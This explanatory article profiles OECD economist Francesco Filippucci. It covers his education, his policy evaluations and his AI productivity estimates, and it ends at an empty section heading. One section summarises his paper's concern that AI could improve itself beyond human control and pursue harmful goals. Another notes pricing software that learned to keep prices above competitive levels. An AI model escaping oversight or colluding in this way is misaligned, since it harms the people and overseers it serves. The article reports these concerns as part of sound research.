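# Francesco Filippucci: career and research of an OECD economist working on AI and productivity

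## Who is Francesco Filippucci, and how was he trained?

Francesco Filippucci is an Italian economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. He co-wrote its main estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) may raise productivity. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), the source of the best-known estimate, puts the gain for the United States at 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of extra growth in output per hour each year for a decade. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extends the estimates to all seven large economies of the G7. The estimated gains range from 0.2 points a year in countries such as Italy and Japan, if firms adopt AI slowly, to 1.3 points in the United States and Britain, if firms adopt it quickly and the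 technology keeps improving.

Those are large numbers for economies whose productivity has grown by only 1 to 1.5% a year in recent decades, and officials outside Paris have taken an interest. Ukraine's central bank, for example, hosts the slides of Filippucci, Gal and Schief's presentation *Miracle or Myth?* (2025).

Filippucci trained as a labour economist, not as a specialist in AI and productivity. His doctorate was about whether particular government programmes work, and neither of his two public CVs lists AI as a research topic.

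### The OECD and its terms

The OECD does economic analysis for its member governments. Filippucci works in its Economics Department, which studies growth, productivity and economic policy. The chief economist runs the department and, according to the OECD's *Chief Economist* page, also speaks for the Secretary-General on economic issues and takes part in G7 and G20 meetings. Stefano Scarpetta has held the post since April 2026. Before that, he had led the OECD's work on employment and social affairs since 2013 (OECD, 2026).

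Most of Filippucci's AI research came out as working papers in a numbered series, the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers. Working papers present research by named staff members and their co-authors, often still in progress, and carry less official weight than a statement by the chief economist. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) begins with the standard notice that its arguments are the authors' own and should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

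The authors still get advice from others. In *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2024) thank about thirty OECD colleagues for guidance or comments, along with government delegates to a working party of the OECD's Economic Policy Committee. Governments therefore had a chance to react to the draft, but they did not adopt the result.

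On 4 December 2026 Scarpetta, speaking for the OECD as its chief economist, presented its Economic Outlook and said that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, according to *Ocse*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. His range is much like one in *Miracle or Myth?*, but the agency did not report where he got it or which kind of productivity he meant. The range may come from Filippucci's work, but the resemblance alone is not enough to establish that.

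Which kind of productivity is not a quibble, because the size of the number depends on it. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. By the OECD's count in *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment*, output per hour grew by 1.2% across its member countries in 2024, twice the 0.6% of the year before. Output per hour can rise because workers have more machines and software to work with, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because the same labour and capital yield more than they did. Growth of the latter sort is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). OECD statisticians call it multifactor productivity and define it, in *Productivity patterns across industries*, as the part of labour productivity growth that capital deepening does not explain. As a sum:

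growth of output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of national income and capital per hour grows by 1.5% a year, capital deepening adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. If output per hour grows by 1.2%, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) must account for the other 0.7 points. Economists calculate TFP growth as this remainder because they can't observe it directly, so it includes any errors in measuring labour, capital or output.

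The same calculation explains why *Miracle or Myth?* gives a range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for AI's effect on TFP growth, but 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity growth. When AI raises TFP, investment becomes more profitable, so firms add capital and output per hour rises by more than TFP did. With capital's share of income at a third, the standard growth model multiplies the TFP gain by 1.5 in the long run, which is about the ratio between the two ranges. The journal version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), also gives a maximum of 0.9 points a year, but for TFP growth, so its estimate is higher than the 2024 paper's.

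All of these papers use the term "general-purpose technology", which means one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity, computers or the internet. (Economists shorten it to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.) In their first AI paper, of April 2024, Filippucci and colleagues treat AI as the newest general-purpose technology, with two unusual traits. It may be able to operate with little human direction, and it can improve itself. They also class AI and computers, but not steam or electricity, as a "method of invention". Much of the hope about growth depends on this classification, because a technology that speeds up research could raise the rate of growth itself, while one that only improves existing processes raises productivity once.

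### Milan and New Haven

Filippucci took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Bocconi University in Milan. He studied international economics, management and finance for his bachelor's, from 2012 to 2015, and spent a semester of 2014 on exchange at the University of California, Berkeley. He then took a master's in economics and social sciences on a full-tuition scholarship. He finished both degrees with the top mark, 110 out of 110 with honours. The dates here come mainly from a CV he wrote after he started at the OECD in 2022. An earlier CV, which he wrote as a doctoral student, has more detail.

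Filippucci's first policy job was at the Democratic Party, Italy's main centre-left party. He worked in Rome as a policy assistant under the economist Filippo Taddei from May to September 2015.

He also helped to found Tortuga, a student think tank on economics and public policy. His earlier CV lists him as co-founder and president from May 2015, but the later one lists him as founder from September 2018. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Tortuga's members gave 2015 as the founding year in the slides of *Ci pensiamo noi!* (2021), and Francesco Armillei, who later wrote a paper on Covid-19 with Filippucci, dates his own presidency of the group from 2017 in his *Curriculum Vitae*. So Tortuga began while Filippucci was finishing his bachelor's degree. He stayed until 2020, so given Armillei's presidency, he cannot have been president the whole time.

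In 2021, Tortuga's members described themselves as economists under 30, with an average age of 25, and said they had named the group after a pub in Milan. They wrote articles and reports, and worked with established economists such as Tito Boeri and Carlo Cottarelli. They said they used evidence to evaluate existing policies before proposing anything. Filippucci's doctoral thesis would also evaluate existing policies, using much more advanced statistical methods.

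He spent the second year of his master's, from August 2016 to June 2017, on exchange at Yale University. There he sat in on first-year doctoral courses in microeconomics, macroeconomics, economic history and political economics. American doctoral students take such courses before they start their own research, and he had seen the material more than a year before he enrolled for a doctorate in Paris.

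His master's thesis was also in political economics. Its title in his earlier CV, *Demand for Populism: a Behavioral Profiling*, suggests a focus on voters and the habits of mind that might draw them to populist parties, rather than on the parties and leaders that most writing on populism covers. His supervisor was Guido Tabellini, a Bocconi economist known for work on how politics shapes economic policy. From June 2017 to January 2018 Filippucci was also a research assistant at Bocconi, working on Tabellini's project about behavioural patterns in voting and Thomas Le Barbanchon's project about the macroeconomic effects of unemployment insurance. Le Barbanchon's project is the first clear sign in his record of labour economics, the field he then chose.

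In January and February 2018, between his master's and his doctorate, Filippucci managed the campaign of Tommaso Nannicini, an economist who won a seat in the Italian Senate at the general election that March. Nannicini was a candidate for the Democratic Party, for which Filippucci had worked before, although Tortuga, which Filippucci had co-founded, called itself independent of parties. His later CV lists the campaign as a disclosure. He then spent the spring and early summer as an intern in London at Frontier Economics, a consultancy, where he did microeconomic and market analysis for the competition and public policy teams.

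### Paris and Berkeley

In September 2018 Filippucci began a doctorate at the Paris School of Economics, in its labour and public economics group. His supervisor was Marc Gurgand, of the French national research centre CNRS. NORFACE, a network of European agencies that fund social science, paid for the first three years, and the school's labour chair paid for the fourth. The doctorate came with an agreement with the statistics and research arm of the French labour ministry, and at least one of his projects used administrative records that he had helped the ministry put together.

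At the same time, he worked as an economist with the Institut des politiques publiques, a French institute that evaluates public policies, and until June 2020 he also did independent consulting on the side. He wrote a report with the political scientist Maurizio Ferrera on social sustainability in banking, covering eight countries, and coordinated a research assistant in each. With Marco Palladino, he evaluated a client's training course on the rules of financial advice. They compared results with an estimate of what would have happened without the course, then taught the client's staff to do the same. He also studied how attractive Turin was to a manufacturing business, with Jacopo Bassetto and Andrea Cerrato.

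In 2019 Filippucci co-founded the Local Opportunities Lab, which, like the Turin project, needed data on a very small geographical scale. On the page *Local Opportunities Lab*, another founder calls it the first hub in Italy for fine-grained data on local opportunities and geographical inequality. Its core is a dataset that puts many variables for Italian municipalities or smaller areas into a consistent form over a long period. The founders wanted to build on this dataset with a network of researchers and a service for institutions that needed such data.

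Filippucci's later CV lists six press articles from 2018 to 2020, apart from those he wrote with Tortuga. Two appeared in *Corriere della Sera* in July 2018, one of them a call for the European Union to invest in social policy again. Others are closer to his research. A December 2019 piece in the French magazine *Personnel* is about whether vocational training is a good investment, a question he also studied in his doctorate. In August 2020 the Italian economics site Lavoce.info published an article, drawn from his work with Armillei, that used municipal data to map the risk from the coronavirus.

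From September to December 2021, Filippucci was back at Berkeley, this time as a visiting doctoral student hosted by David Card, who won a share of the Nobel prize in economics that October. Filippucci was studying active labour-market policies, which try to get people into jobs through training, counselling or work experience rather than only paying them benefits. Card had co-written two broad reviews of the evidence on the same subject, published in 2010 and 2018, and the research page *ALMP and other policy evaluations* links to both. Filippucci also presented his work at Berkeley's labour economics lunch seminar in 2021.

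He defended his thesis, *What Works?*, on 5 October 2022. It evaluates three public policies in labour and public economics. Besides Gurgand, the Paris School of Economics lists four jury members: Camille Hémet of Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, Paolo Pinotti of Bocconi, Alexandra Roulet of the business school INSEAD, and Christopher Walters of Berkeley. Filippucci was already a consultant in the Italian Prime Minister's office when he defended the thesis, and he had started another post at the OECD the month before.

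## What did he study before artificial intelligence?

Before he worked on AI, Filippucci measured how particular policies and events affected people's jobs, incomes and health. His main study was of Garantie Jeunes ("youth guarantee"), a French programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 25 who were not in employment, education or training (NEETs). He also studied a French training subsidy, budget cuts in small Italian towns and deaths from Covid-19.

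### Garantie Jeunes

The Garantie Jeunes study was his job-market paper, the paper a new economics PhD shows employers as a sample of their research. Governments often give unemployed people both cash and help with finding work. Economists had measured the effect of each while holding the other fixed, but not their combined effect. That effect could be negative, because the cash might discourage work more than the help increases it. In *What Do NEETs Need?*, Filippucci (2022) set out to measure the combined effect.

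The year-long programme began with six weeks of classes, in groups of 10 to 20, on how to look for a job, write applications, be on time and plan a week. For the next ten months, a counsellor was in touch with participants about every three weeks and proposed short spells of work experience. Participants also received a monthly payment equal to the French minimum income (€484.82 in April 2018), which people under 25 could not normally claim. They could earn up to €300 a month without reducing the payment. Above that, it fell by about 55 cents for each extra euro earned, reaching zero at 80% of the full-time minimum wage.

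Filippucci combined files from the local youth employment centres that ran the programme with social security records of job contracts. The data covered about 2 million people who registered at the centres between 2013 and 2016. He could not simply compare participants with everyone else, because local commissions had chosen participants partly for their motivation, and only 21% of participants had worked in the quarter before they registered, compared with 35% of all registrants.

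He instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that gets a policy with the change over the same period in a group that does not. Suppose employment rises from 40% to 46% in a town with a new programme, and from 42% to 45% in a town without one. Employment in the first town would probably have risen by 3 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the programme is the other 3 points. The estimate is right only if employment in both towns would have changed by the same amount without the programme, though it need not have started at the same level.

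Garantie Jeunes began as a pilot in October 2013, expanded to more areas in waves, and reached the whole country in January 2017. This gives a researcher many comparisons, but it can bias the standard calculation, which partly compares places just getting the programme with places that already have it. If the effect grows over time, the calculation treats the growth in the early places as a trend that would have happened anyway and wrongly subtracts it. The economists Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille had developed a version that avoids this problem.

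Filippucci had to adapt their version further. Young people usually register at a centre when they start looking for work, so few have jobs at first and more find them over time. He therefore compared only people who had registered equally long ago. For example, he might compare people two quarters after they registered at a centre that had the programme to an earlier intake at the same centre, two quarters after registration but before the programme arrived. He then subtracted the difference between the same two intakes at centres where neither intake had yet had access to the programme.

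In the second year after the programme became available to them, employment among all the young people at a centre was 1.15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Only about 6.3% of them had enrolled, so if the programme affected only those who enrolled, it raised their employment by about 18 points (1.15 divided by 0.063). Filippucci then separated people who had finished the programme from those still in it. He estimated that finishing it raised employment by 21 points, from about 33% to 54%, and working time by 49 hours a quarter. Hourly wages did not change significantly. The estimated effect on employment during the programme was negative but not significant at the 5% level.

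The estimates shrank as he revised the paper. In January 2022 Filippucci reported gains of 33 points and 72 hours, and the summary in his later CV gives 26 points and 71 hours. The figures of 21 points and 49 hours come from September 2022 and may not be his last, since a version with a new subtitle, *What do NEETs need?*, followed in 2025. The employment figures are all compatible with one another, because the 95% confidence interval around 21 points runs from about 2 to 40. The estimate for hours is weaker still and just misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Mathilde Gaini and colleagues, who evaluated the pilot with a survey, had found an employment gain of 22 points, which gives his estimate some support.

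The extra jobs were mostly temporary or agency work, with almost no gain in permanent contracts, and they seem to have gone entirely to people with an upper secondary education. Filippucci estimated that the programme's benefits exceeded its costs by only 19%. He warned that expanding the programme might eliminate even this margin, since less carefully selected participants might gain less. In 2023 the paper won the first best-paper award of an Italian institute for policy evaluation, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *The FBK-Irvapp best paper in Public Policy Evaluation award 2023*.

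Filippucci explains the lack of an effect during the programme by saying that opposing effects cancelled out. Classes and work placements took up 25 working days in the first quarter and 15 in the second, which left less time to look for a job (economists call this "lock-in"). The gradual withdrawal of the payment worked like a 55% tax on earnings between €300 and about €1,100 a month. The classes and counselling offset both effects by making participants better at finding work.

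The best evidence for the tax effect comes from the second half of the year, when most of the classes were over but the payments continued. The share of participants who earned between €300 and €1,100 a month was 15 percentage points lower than it would have been without the programme. The share who earned less than €300 was 8 points higher, and the share who earned more than €1,100 was 13 points higher. Neither of these groups faced the tax. After the payments stopped, the share in the middle range was 19 points higher than it would have been without the programme.

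To estimate the size of each effect, Filippucci built a model in which people choose how much they want to work and then have some chance of finding such a job. He estimated that lock-in cut employment by about 40%, that the tax cut it by 48% to 85% in the range where it applied, that the support more than doubled it, and that having the cash in hand made little difference. These figures are less certain than the overall result because the model assumes, for instance, that everyone earns the same hourly wage, and some of the estimates that go into it cannot be literally true. Those for the period after the programme imply that, without it, a negative share of participants (−3.5%) would have earned between €300 and €1,100.

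The model did pass one outside check, against an earlier French experiment that gave young jobseekers a similar amount of cash over two years but only the standard support. Chiodi, Crépon and John (2026), in *Conditional Cash Transfers on the Labor Market*, call that experiment the first pure test of a randomised payment tied to taking part in such support. According to Filippucci, a 2020 draft of their study put the first-year fall in employment at 7% to 13%, and his model gives very similar figures.

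### Who gains from a training subsidy?

With Éloïse Corazza of the French labour ministry, Filippucci studied the Compte personnel de formation (CPF), an account in which French workers build up credits to spend on training courses of their choice. The scheme cost about €650 million a year as of 2018. At that time the accounts held hours, not euros, and the value of an hour depended on the worker's industry. Each industry's training agency set its own maximum payment and had an incentive to set it high, because unspent money went to other industries. In January 2019 the government fixed the value at €15 an hour for everyone. The maximum fell by €33 on average, but more in some industries than in others. *Who Profits from General Training Subsidies?* (Corazza and Filippucci, 2022) uses this difference to compare courses that lost a lot of subsidy with courses that lost little.

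They found no significant change in the hours of training that workers took. For every euro of subsidy that workers actually lost, the price of an hour of training fell by 53 cents, so the worker paid only 47 cents more. Training companies' revenues and profits also fell, but there was no significant change in their costs, their staff numbers or the number of companies offering each kind of course.

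The finding on hours is less precise than the paper's claim to exclude, with 95% confidence, an effect of more than 10% on the amount of training. For a cut of €33, 10% is roughly one standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the data are consistent with a change of nearly 20%.

Economists call the division of a subsidy between buyers and sellers its incidence. It depends on elasticities, which measure by what percentage the quantity that people buy or sell changes when the price changes by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market,

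producers' share = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Producers get more of the subsidy when supply is less elastic, because extra demand pushes up the price if they can't easily offer more courses. *Who Profits from Training Subsidies?* (Corazza and Filippucci, 2022), another version of the paper, puts supply at 15% to 50% less elastic than demand. If demand elasticity is 1, supply elasticity is between 0.85 and 0.5, so the producers' share is between 54% (1 ÷ 1.85) and 67% (1 ÷ 1.5). The estimate of 53 cents per euro is just below this range. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 79 cents, so producers probably took a substantial part of the subsidy, but not necessarily more than half.

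According to the formula, producers should get almost none of the subsidy if workers buy the same amount of training whatever it costs, because the elasticity of demand is then close to zero. Producers can get half only if supply is about as inelastic as demand, which would mean that training companies offer nearly the same number of hours at any price. Corazza and Filippucci think imperfect competition is more likely. Workers can't easily judge the quality of a course in advance, and the certificates that the state requires may keep new companies out. Buyers also have little reason to compare prices when the subsidy covers the whole cost, as it often did before 2019. The steady number of companies fits this explanation, since a competitive market should lose some of them when profits fall. But Corazza and Filippucci acknowledge that their data can't separate market power from inelastic supply.

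On either explanation, the subsidy mainly moved money to training companies and to workers who would have trained anyway. The authors advise governments to make the training market more competitive before subsidising it.

### Budget cuts and Covid-19 in Italian towns

Filippucci and Andrea Cerrato, later joined by Simone Valle, studied how much income a town's residents lose when the town hall cuts its budget. They used data that researchers at the Local Opportunities Lab helped collect. The usual measure is a multiplier, which here is the number of euros of local income lost for each euro of improvement in the town's budget balance. Most recent estimates of local multipliers are between 1.5 and 1.8, but they come from cases where a central government spent extra money, and cuts may not have an equal and opposite effect.

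Italy had exempted towns of fewer than 5,000 residents from its strict budget rules since 2001. In 2013 it extended the rules to towns with more than 1,000. In *Balanced Budget Requirements and Local Austerity Multipliers* (2023), Cerrato, Filippucci and Valle compared towns just below 5,000 residents with towns just above, before and after the change. A comparison at a single date could not have separated the effect of the budget rules from the effects of mayors' pay and town council rules, which also differ on either side of 5,000.

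The towns that came under the rules improved their budget balance by 0.6% to 1% of local income, almost entirely by investing less, above all in sports facilities and urban planning. They did not raise taxes. Residents' declared income hardly changed. The multiplier was between 0.23 and 0.58, depending on how close to 5,000 residents a town had to be to be included, and was never significantly different from zero. The paper's claim to rule out a multiplier of 1.5 with 95% confidence holds for its preferred comparison, which uses towns within 1,000 residents of the threshold, but not for the other three.

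Earlier results differed slightly. Filippucci's later CV mentions a 0.25% fall in declared income, significant only in the third year, and suggests that much of it may reflect people who changed their official residence only on paper. *The Impact of Austerity Policies on Local Income* (Cerrato and Filippucci, 2022) then found no fall over eight years. The cuts could still have done harm despite the low multiplier. Cerrato and colleagues cite evidence that pupils did worse where towns invested less in schools, and Filippucci had begun a project with Jacopo Bassetto on local investment and test scores.

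*Did Covid-19 hit harder in peripheral areas?* (2021), which he wrote with Francesco Armillei and Thomas Fletcher, appeared in *Economics and Human Biology*. Armillei, who worked on it as a master's student, told Weiwei Chen in *COVID in Italy, the Most Affected are the Peripheral Municipalities* that they wanted more detail than a comparison of regions, or of north and south, could give. They used triple differences, a method that adds a comparison to difference-in-differences. They report that excess mortality in March 2020 was almost twice as high in peripheral areas as in central ones, with 1.2 additional deaths per 1,000 inhabitants.

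In an early version of the paper, which Filippucci describes in his first CV, towns with higher mortality tended to have lower incomes, less education, more industrial workers and cheaper houses. These features mostly occur together, so the authors could not tell which of them mattered for mortality.

### From evaluation to projection

In all of this work, Filippucci studied past events. He estimated what would have happened without them by looking at people or places that the events had affected less or not at all. His results could be wrong if the comparison was a bad one, but he could test for some of the possible flaws and put a margin of error on his estimates.

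He can't do the same for the effect of AI on a whole economy over the next ten years, because those years haven't happened yet and there will probably be no similar economy without AI to compare it with. In *Miracle or Myth?*, he and his co-authors started from assumptions about how much AI helps with particular tasks, how much of the economy's work it could affect and how many firms will use it, then calculated the resulting gain. Their range of estimates is only as reliable as these assumptions. It shows how much the result changes when the assumptions change, and is not a confidence interval.

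In the training study, Corazza and Filippucci noted that earlier experiments with training vouchers involved too few people to affect prices, and so could not show what a national subsidy would do. Projections based on experiments in which AI speeds up the work of a few hundred people have the same limitation, because prices, wages and the mix of industries may all change once a whole country uses AI.

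## How did he join the OECD and start working on AI?

Filippucci joined the OECD as a consultant in September 2022 and published his first paper on AI there in April 2024. Neither his CV nor his author notes gives a reason for the move to AI. His projects and co-authors suggest that he came to the subject through the G20 and G7 summits and a project with the Italian Treasury.

When Filippucci joined the OECD, he was already working for the Italian government. In March 2022 he had become an economic consultant to the department for economic policy planning in the Prime Minister's office in Rome, under the economist Marco Leonardi. He stayed until January 2023, so he held both posts for several months. According to his later CV, he was on a task force at the OECD for background papers for G20 and G7 summits.

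It isn't clear when he went from consultant to economist. The author note on the April 2024 paper lists him in the Economics Department but gives no job title. The byline of the blog post in which he and colleagues introduced *Miracle or Myth?* that November doesn't give one either.

### His co-authors

Filippucci's most senior co-author on the first AI paper was Giuseppe Nicoletti, who had run the Economics Department's Structural Policy Analysis Division from 2004 to 2021. According to Bocconi University's *Giuseppe Nicoletti*, he had once worked at the Italian antitrust authority, and he also coordinated the department's support for Italy's G20 presidency in 2021, which included work on digitalisation and productivity. By 2024 he was at Luiss University in Rome.

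Cecilia Jona-Lasinio, a professor at Luiss Business School, studies intangible assets such as software, data, research and brands. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, treats AI as a technology that makes creating such assets more efficient. Alvaro Leandro was an economist at the OECD and CaixaBank, according to the author notes to *Should AI stay or should AI go?*, a 2024 column about the same research. The fifth author was Peter Gal of the Economics Department.

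Filippucci, Nicoletti and Jona-Lasinio also worked on digital finance with Filippo Bontadini and Alessandro Saia. In *Digitalisation of financial services, access to finance and aggregate economic performance* (Bontadini et al., 2024), they measured how digitalised the financial industry was in 21 OECD countries from 1995 to 2018. Where its digitalisation rose by 10%, productivity growth in the average industry was 0.1 percentage points higher, and the link was stronger in industries that rely on intangible assets. The first AI paper cites this study, so the work on digital finance was probably well advanced by April 2024, but it is unclear which of the two he started first.

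### The case for a large effect

Filippucci and four co-authors wrote *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* as part of a joint project between the OECD and Italy's Treasury. The paper mainly reviews other people's research. Filippucci and his colleagues describe AI as a production technology with four main inputs: skilled people, software, data and computing power. Each is of little use without the others, so a company that controls a scarce one can hold back everyone who needs it, which matters later in the paper.

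They classify AI as a general-purpose technology partly because AI patents draw citations from inventors in a wider range of fields than other patents do. To show that AI may also be a method of invention, they cite a 2023 *Nature* survey in which more than 80% of some 1,600 researchers expected AI tools to become useful, very useful or essential in their field within a decade. This is weak evidence, because the survey was voluntary and measured expectations, not discoveries.

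The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek had used illustrative numbers to show the effect of faster invention, comparing two scenarios with a baseline of 1.5% productivity growth a year. In the first, AI makes cognitive work 30% more productive. Cognitive work is 60% of all labour, so productivity ends up 18% higher after ten years (0.3 × 0.6) and then grows at the baseline rate. In the second, AI also speeds up research, which adds a percentage point to growth every year. That extra point takes about 17 years to add as much as the one-off gain, and the amount it adds keeps growing after that.

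Filippucci and his co-authors doubt the size of the second effect. For more productive research to raise growth from 1.5% to 2.5%, researchers would have to become about two-thirds more productive, but the same scenario assumes a gain of only 30% for cognitive work in general. It also assumes that inventions raise productivity at once, but firms usually take years to adopt them. They call both assumptions "fairly optimistic". At the other extreme, they cite Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 1% to productivity over a decade, partly because he expected much less from AI in research.

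### Evidence from firms and workers

The studies of actual firms covered AI from before ChatGPT, mostly systems that make predictions or recommendations. Their estimates of the gain in labour productivity ranged from 0 to 11%. An OECD study of nine countries found that firms with AI were more productive on average, but in most of those countries the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other digital technology. Productive firms may buy more technology of every kind. In France the difference remained significant for firms that developed their own AI, and a German study with a better method for isolating cause and effect also found a gain.

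The evidence on generative AI came from studies of people doing particular tasks, which found much larger gains, from 10% to 56%. Most were experiments in writing, programming and business consulting that compared people given an AI tool with people who had none. A study of customer support instead relied on the software reaching employees at different times. The five authors summarised the paper in a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 16 April 2024, rounding the two ranges to "up to 10%" for firms and 20–50% for tasks.

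The two ranges do not show that generative AI is several times as useful as earlier AI. A programmer who finishes one kind of task 50% faster also spends time on meetings, planning and other work, so the employer gains much less than 50%. The companies in the studies were also more enthusiastic about AI than most. At the time, fewer than 5% of American firms used AI. Goldman Sachs had suggested that a technology may need to reach about half of firms before its effect shows up in national statistics.

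Even wide adoption of AI could have a smaller effect than expected because of the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth can come to make up more of the economy. In the paper's example, two sectors each employ half of all workers. Productivity grows by 1% a year in one and 3% in the other, for an average of 2%. Suppose AI then replaces so many workers in the faster sector that 80% of all workers end up in the slower one. Once the initial boost from automation has passed, average growth is 1.4% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3%). Even if AI raises growth in the faster sector to 5%, the average is 1.8%, still below the original 2%.

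The example shows that the effect is possible, but not that it is large. According to a footnote, movements of labour between industries have had very little effect on productivity growth in Europe and the United States in recent decades. The effect of AI would depend on whether it mostly replaces workers or helps them, whether it creates new kinds of work, and what people buy with their extra income. Growth could hold up if they spend it on engineering or other professional services that still need many people, but is more likely to slow if they spend it on care and hospitality.

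### Competition and jobs

The paper gives more space to competition than to any other risk. Large models need so much data and computing power that few companies can afford to build them, and models may also improve as people use them, which further helps the first companies. These companies could buy promising rivals early or steer customers towards their own products. High prices would then slow the spread of AI and the resulting productivity gains. The paper also describes developments that could help competition, such as open-source models and methods that might need less data and computing power.

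Their most unusual concern is about software that sets prices. In experiments, pricing programs that learned by trial and error charged more than competitive prices, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Competition law usually requires evidence that people agreed to fix prices, which may not exist when software sets them. They found thin and conflicting evidence from real markets, and they advise regulators to judge case by case.

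They found mixed evidence on how AI affects inequality. An AI assistant made novice or low-skilled customer support agents 34% more productive but barely helped the most experienced. In an experiment with a cross-section of British workers, however, ChatGPT narrowed gaps within occupations but not between them. AI could also shift income from workers to the owners of capital. And if it takes over the simpler tasks in professions such as finance or consulting, young people may lose the entry-level jobs where they would have learned to do the harder ones.

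Filippucci and his co-authors consider mass unemployment possible but don't predict it. Cheaper and better products could raise demand enough to keep people in work, and new tasks could appear, as they did when car factories automated and then needed more designers, technicians and clerks. But if AI improves very quickly, it may be able to do the new tasks before people have time to learn them. In the extreme case, AI would do nearly all work. Redistribution might then protect incomes, but Filippucci and his co-authors still expect the transition to be very hard.

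### Existential risk and governance

The paper also contains Filippucci's clearest statements on AI risk and governance. He and his co-authors write that AI might surpass human abilities and begin to improve itself, until people could no longer control the process. The outcome would then depend on whether its goals were good for humanity, an issue researchers call the alignment problem. A very capable system with the wrong goals could threaten human survival if it were able to direct resources to its own needs. They write that this risk "may justify slowing down or tightly regulating" AI's development.

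Filippucci and his co-authors stop short of calling for a pause. They take the argument from others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones, and put no probability on the outcome. Their most immediate priorities are competition and wide access to AI, followed by training, education and redistribution. In the blog post, they list existential risk among the longer-term uncertainties. Because the paper had five authors, it doesn't reliably show how worried Filippucci himself was.

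They do give reasons for governments to act. Citing Jones, they argue that a responsible developer can do little about existential risk by restraining itself, because its profit-seeking competitors will carry on. They discuss a proposal to regulate AI through computing power, which is easier to detect, trace and withhold than software, data or skills. They suggest independent audits, possibly by public agencies, before companies fully commercialise their systems. They also want governments to plan for a range of futures, from business as usual to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

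Some of these aims conflict. Developers may need to cooperate on safety, but cooperation can also help them avoid competing. For example, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop its own work and assist another developer that comes close to artificial general intelligence. The promise should reduce the pressure to race and cut corners. But the paper cites a legal analysis by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield that treats it as a commitment not to compete, and so as a possible breach of European competition law. The paper offers no solution, but it makes clear that a government can't tell companies to cooperate on safety without changing its competition rules.

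### AI in poorer countries

In December 2025 Filippucci, Jona-Lasinio and Nicoletti published *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* with Tania Chaar. The paper came out of the same project with the Italian Treasury and was part of the research for Italy's G7 presidency. It lists the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation as the contact for comments, and its acknowledgements include several of the directorate's staff, but there is no sign that Filippucci held a post there.

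Chaar and colleagues ask whether AI will help poor countries catch up or leave them further behind. They use the three factors from *Miracle or Myth?* to compare countries. How much AI improves a given task does not clearly differ between rich and poor countries, but rich countries have more work that AI can help with and are likely to adopt it faster.

AI is most useful in finance, computing and professional services, which are small sectors in poor countries, while much of the work in farming is manual. This difference alone makes the estimated gain from AI about 40% smaller in low-income countries than in high-income ones, and 25% smaller in lower-middle-income countries. The estimate uses American figures for each sector in every country, which probably understates the gap, since farms in poor countries employ fewer engineers and other professionals than American farms.

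The barriers to adoption are more basic. In low-income countries, 59% of people have no formal schooling and only 47% have electricity. A standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in mid-2025, about a quarter of the average income there. Price may be the shortest-lived of these obstacles, because much cheaper models were already available. One set of test questions cost more than €900 to run on OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 69%, and about €20 on a cheaper model, which scored 52%. But cheaper models don't help people who can't read or have no electricity, and results are still worse in many languages than in English.

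Poor countries do have one advantage, their young workers. About 75% of workers in low-income countries are under 40, and Americans under 40 are about 1.5 times as likely to use AI at work as older ones. If the same pattern held in low-income countries, adoption there would be 5–10% higher than if their workforce had the age structure of a rich country's. This is a rough calculation, and even if it is right, the advantage is far too small to make up for the missing schools and power lines.

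The authors doubt that poor countries can skip a stage with AI, as some people hope and as many did when they adopted mobile phones without building a full landline network, because AI needs the earlier technology. They note that firms in developing countries did not manage to skip computers and the internet on the way to advanced automation. India and the Philippines are exceptions to the general picture. Relative to national income, people there use AI more than people in rich countries do, possibly because both countries export many computing and business services.

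A country also cannot count on benefiting from AI that others use. Its imports may get cheaper, but its exports become less competitive if its firms go without AI, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The paper therefore recommends that governments help domestic firms adopt AI. Its first priority is electricity and internet connections, followed by skills, access to finance and regulation.

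## What have he, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief concluded about AI and growth?

Filippucci, Gal and Schief concluded that AI could raise American productivity growth over a decade by almost as much as computers and the internet did after 1995, if firms adopt it quickly and in many industries. If adoption is slow, they expect less than half that gain. Their calculations leave out the possibility that AI will match people at all cognitive tasks, which some other economists think would raise growth far more.

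Gal, the senior member of the group, has been at the OECD since 2011 and is deputy head of the Economics Department's Structural Policy Research Division. He previously worked at the International Monetary Fund and Hungary's central bank, and has a doctorate from the Tinbergen Institute in Amsterdam. Schief joined the OECD in 2023 after a doctorate at Brown University. His first work there was on population ageing, including a 2024 paper with Gal and Christophe André on how an ageing society can keep its productivity growing. Katharina Laengle, who joined them for the 2025 G7 paper, is a trade economist who previously worked at the World Trade Organization, according to the author notes of Filippucci and colleagues.

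### From one task to a whole economy

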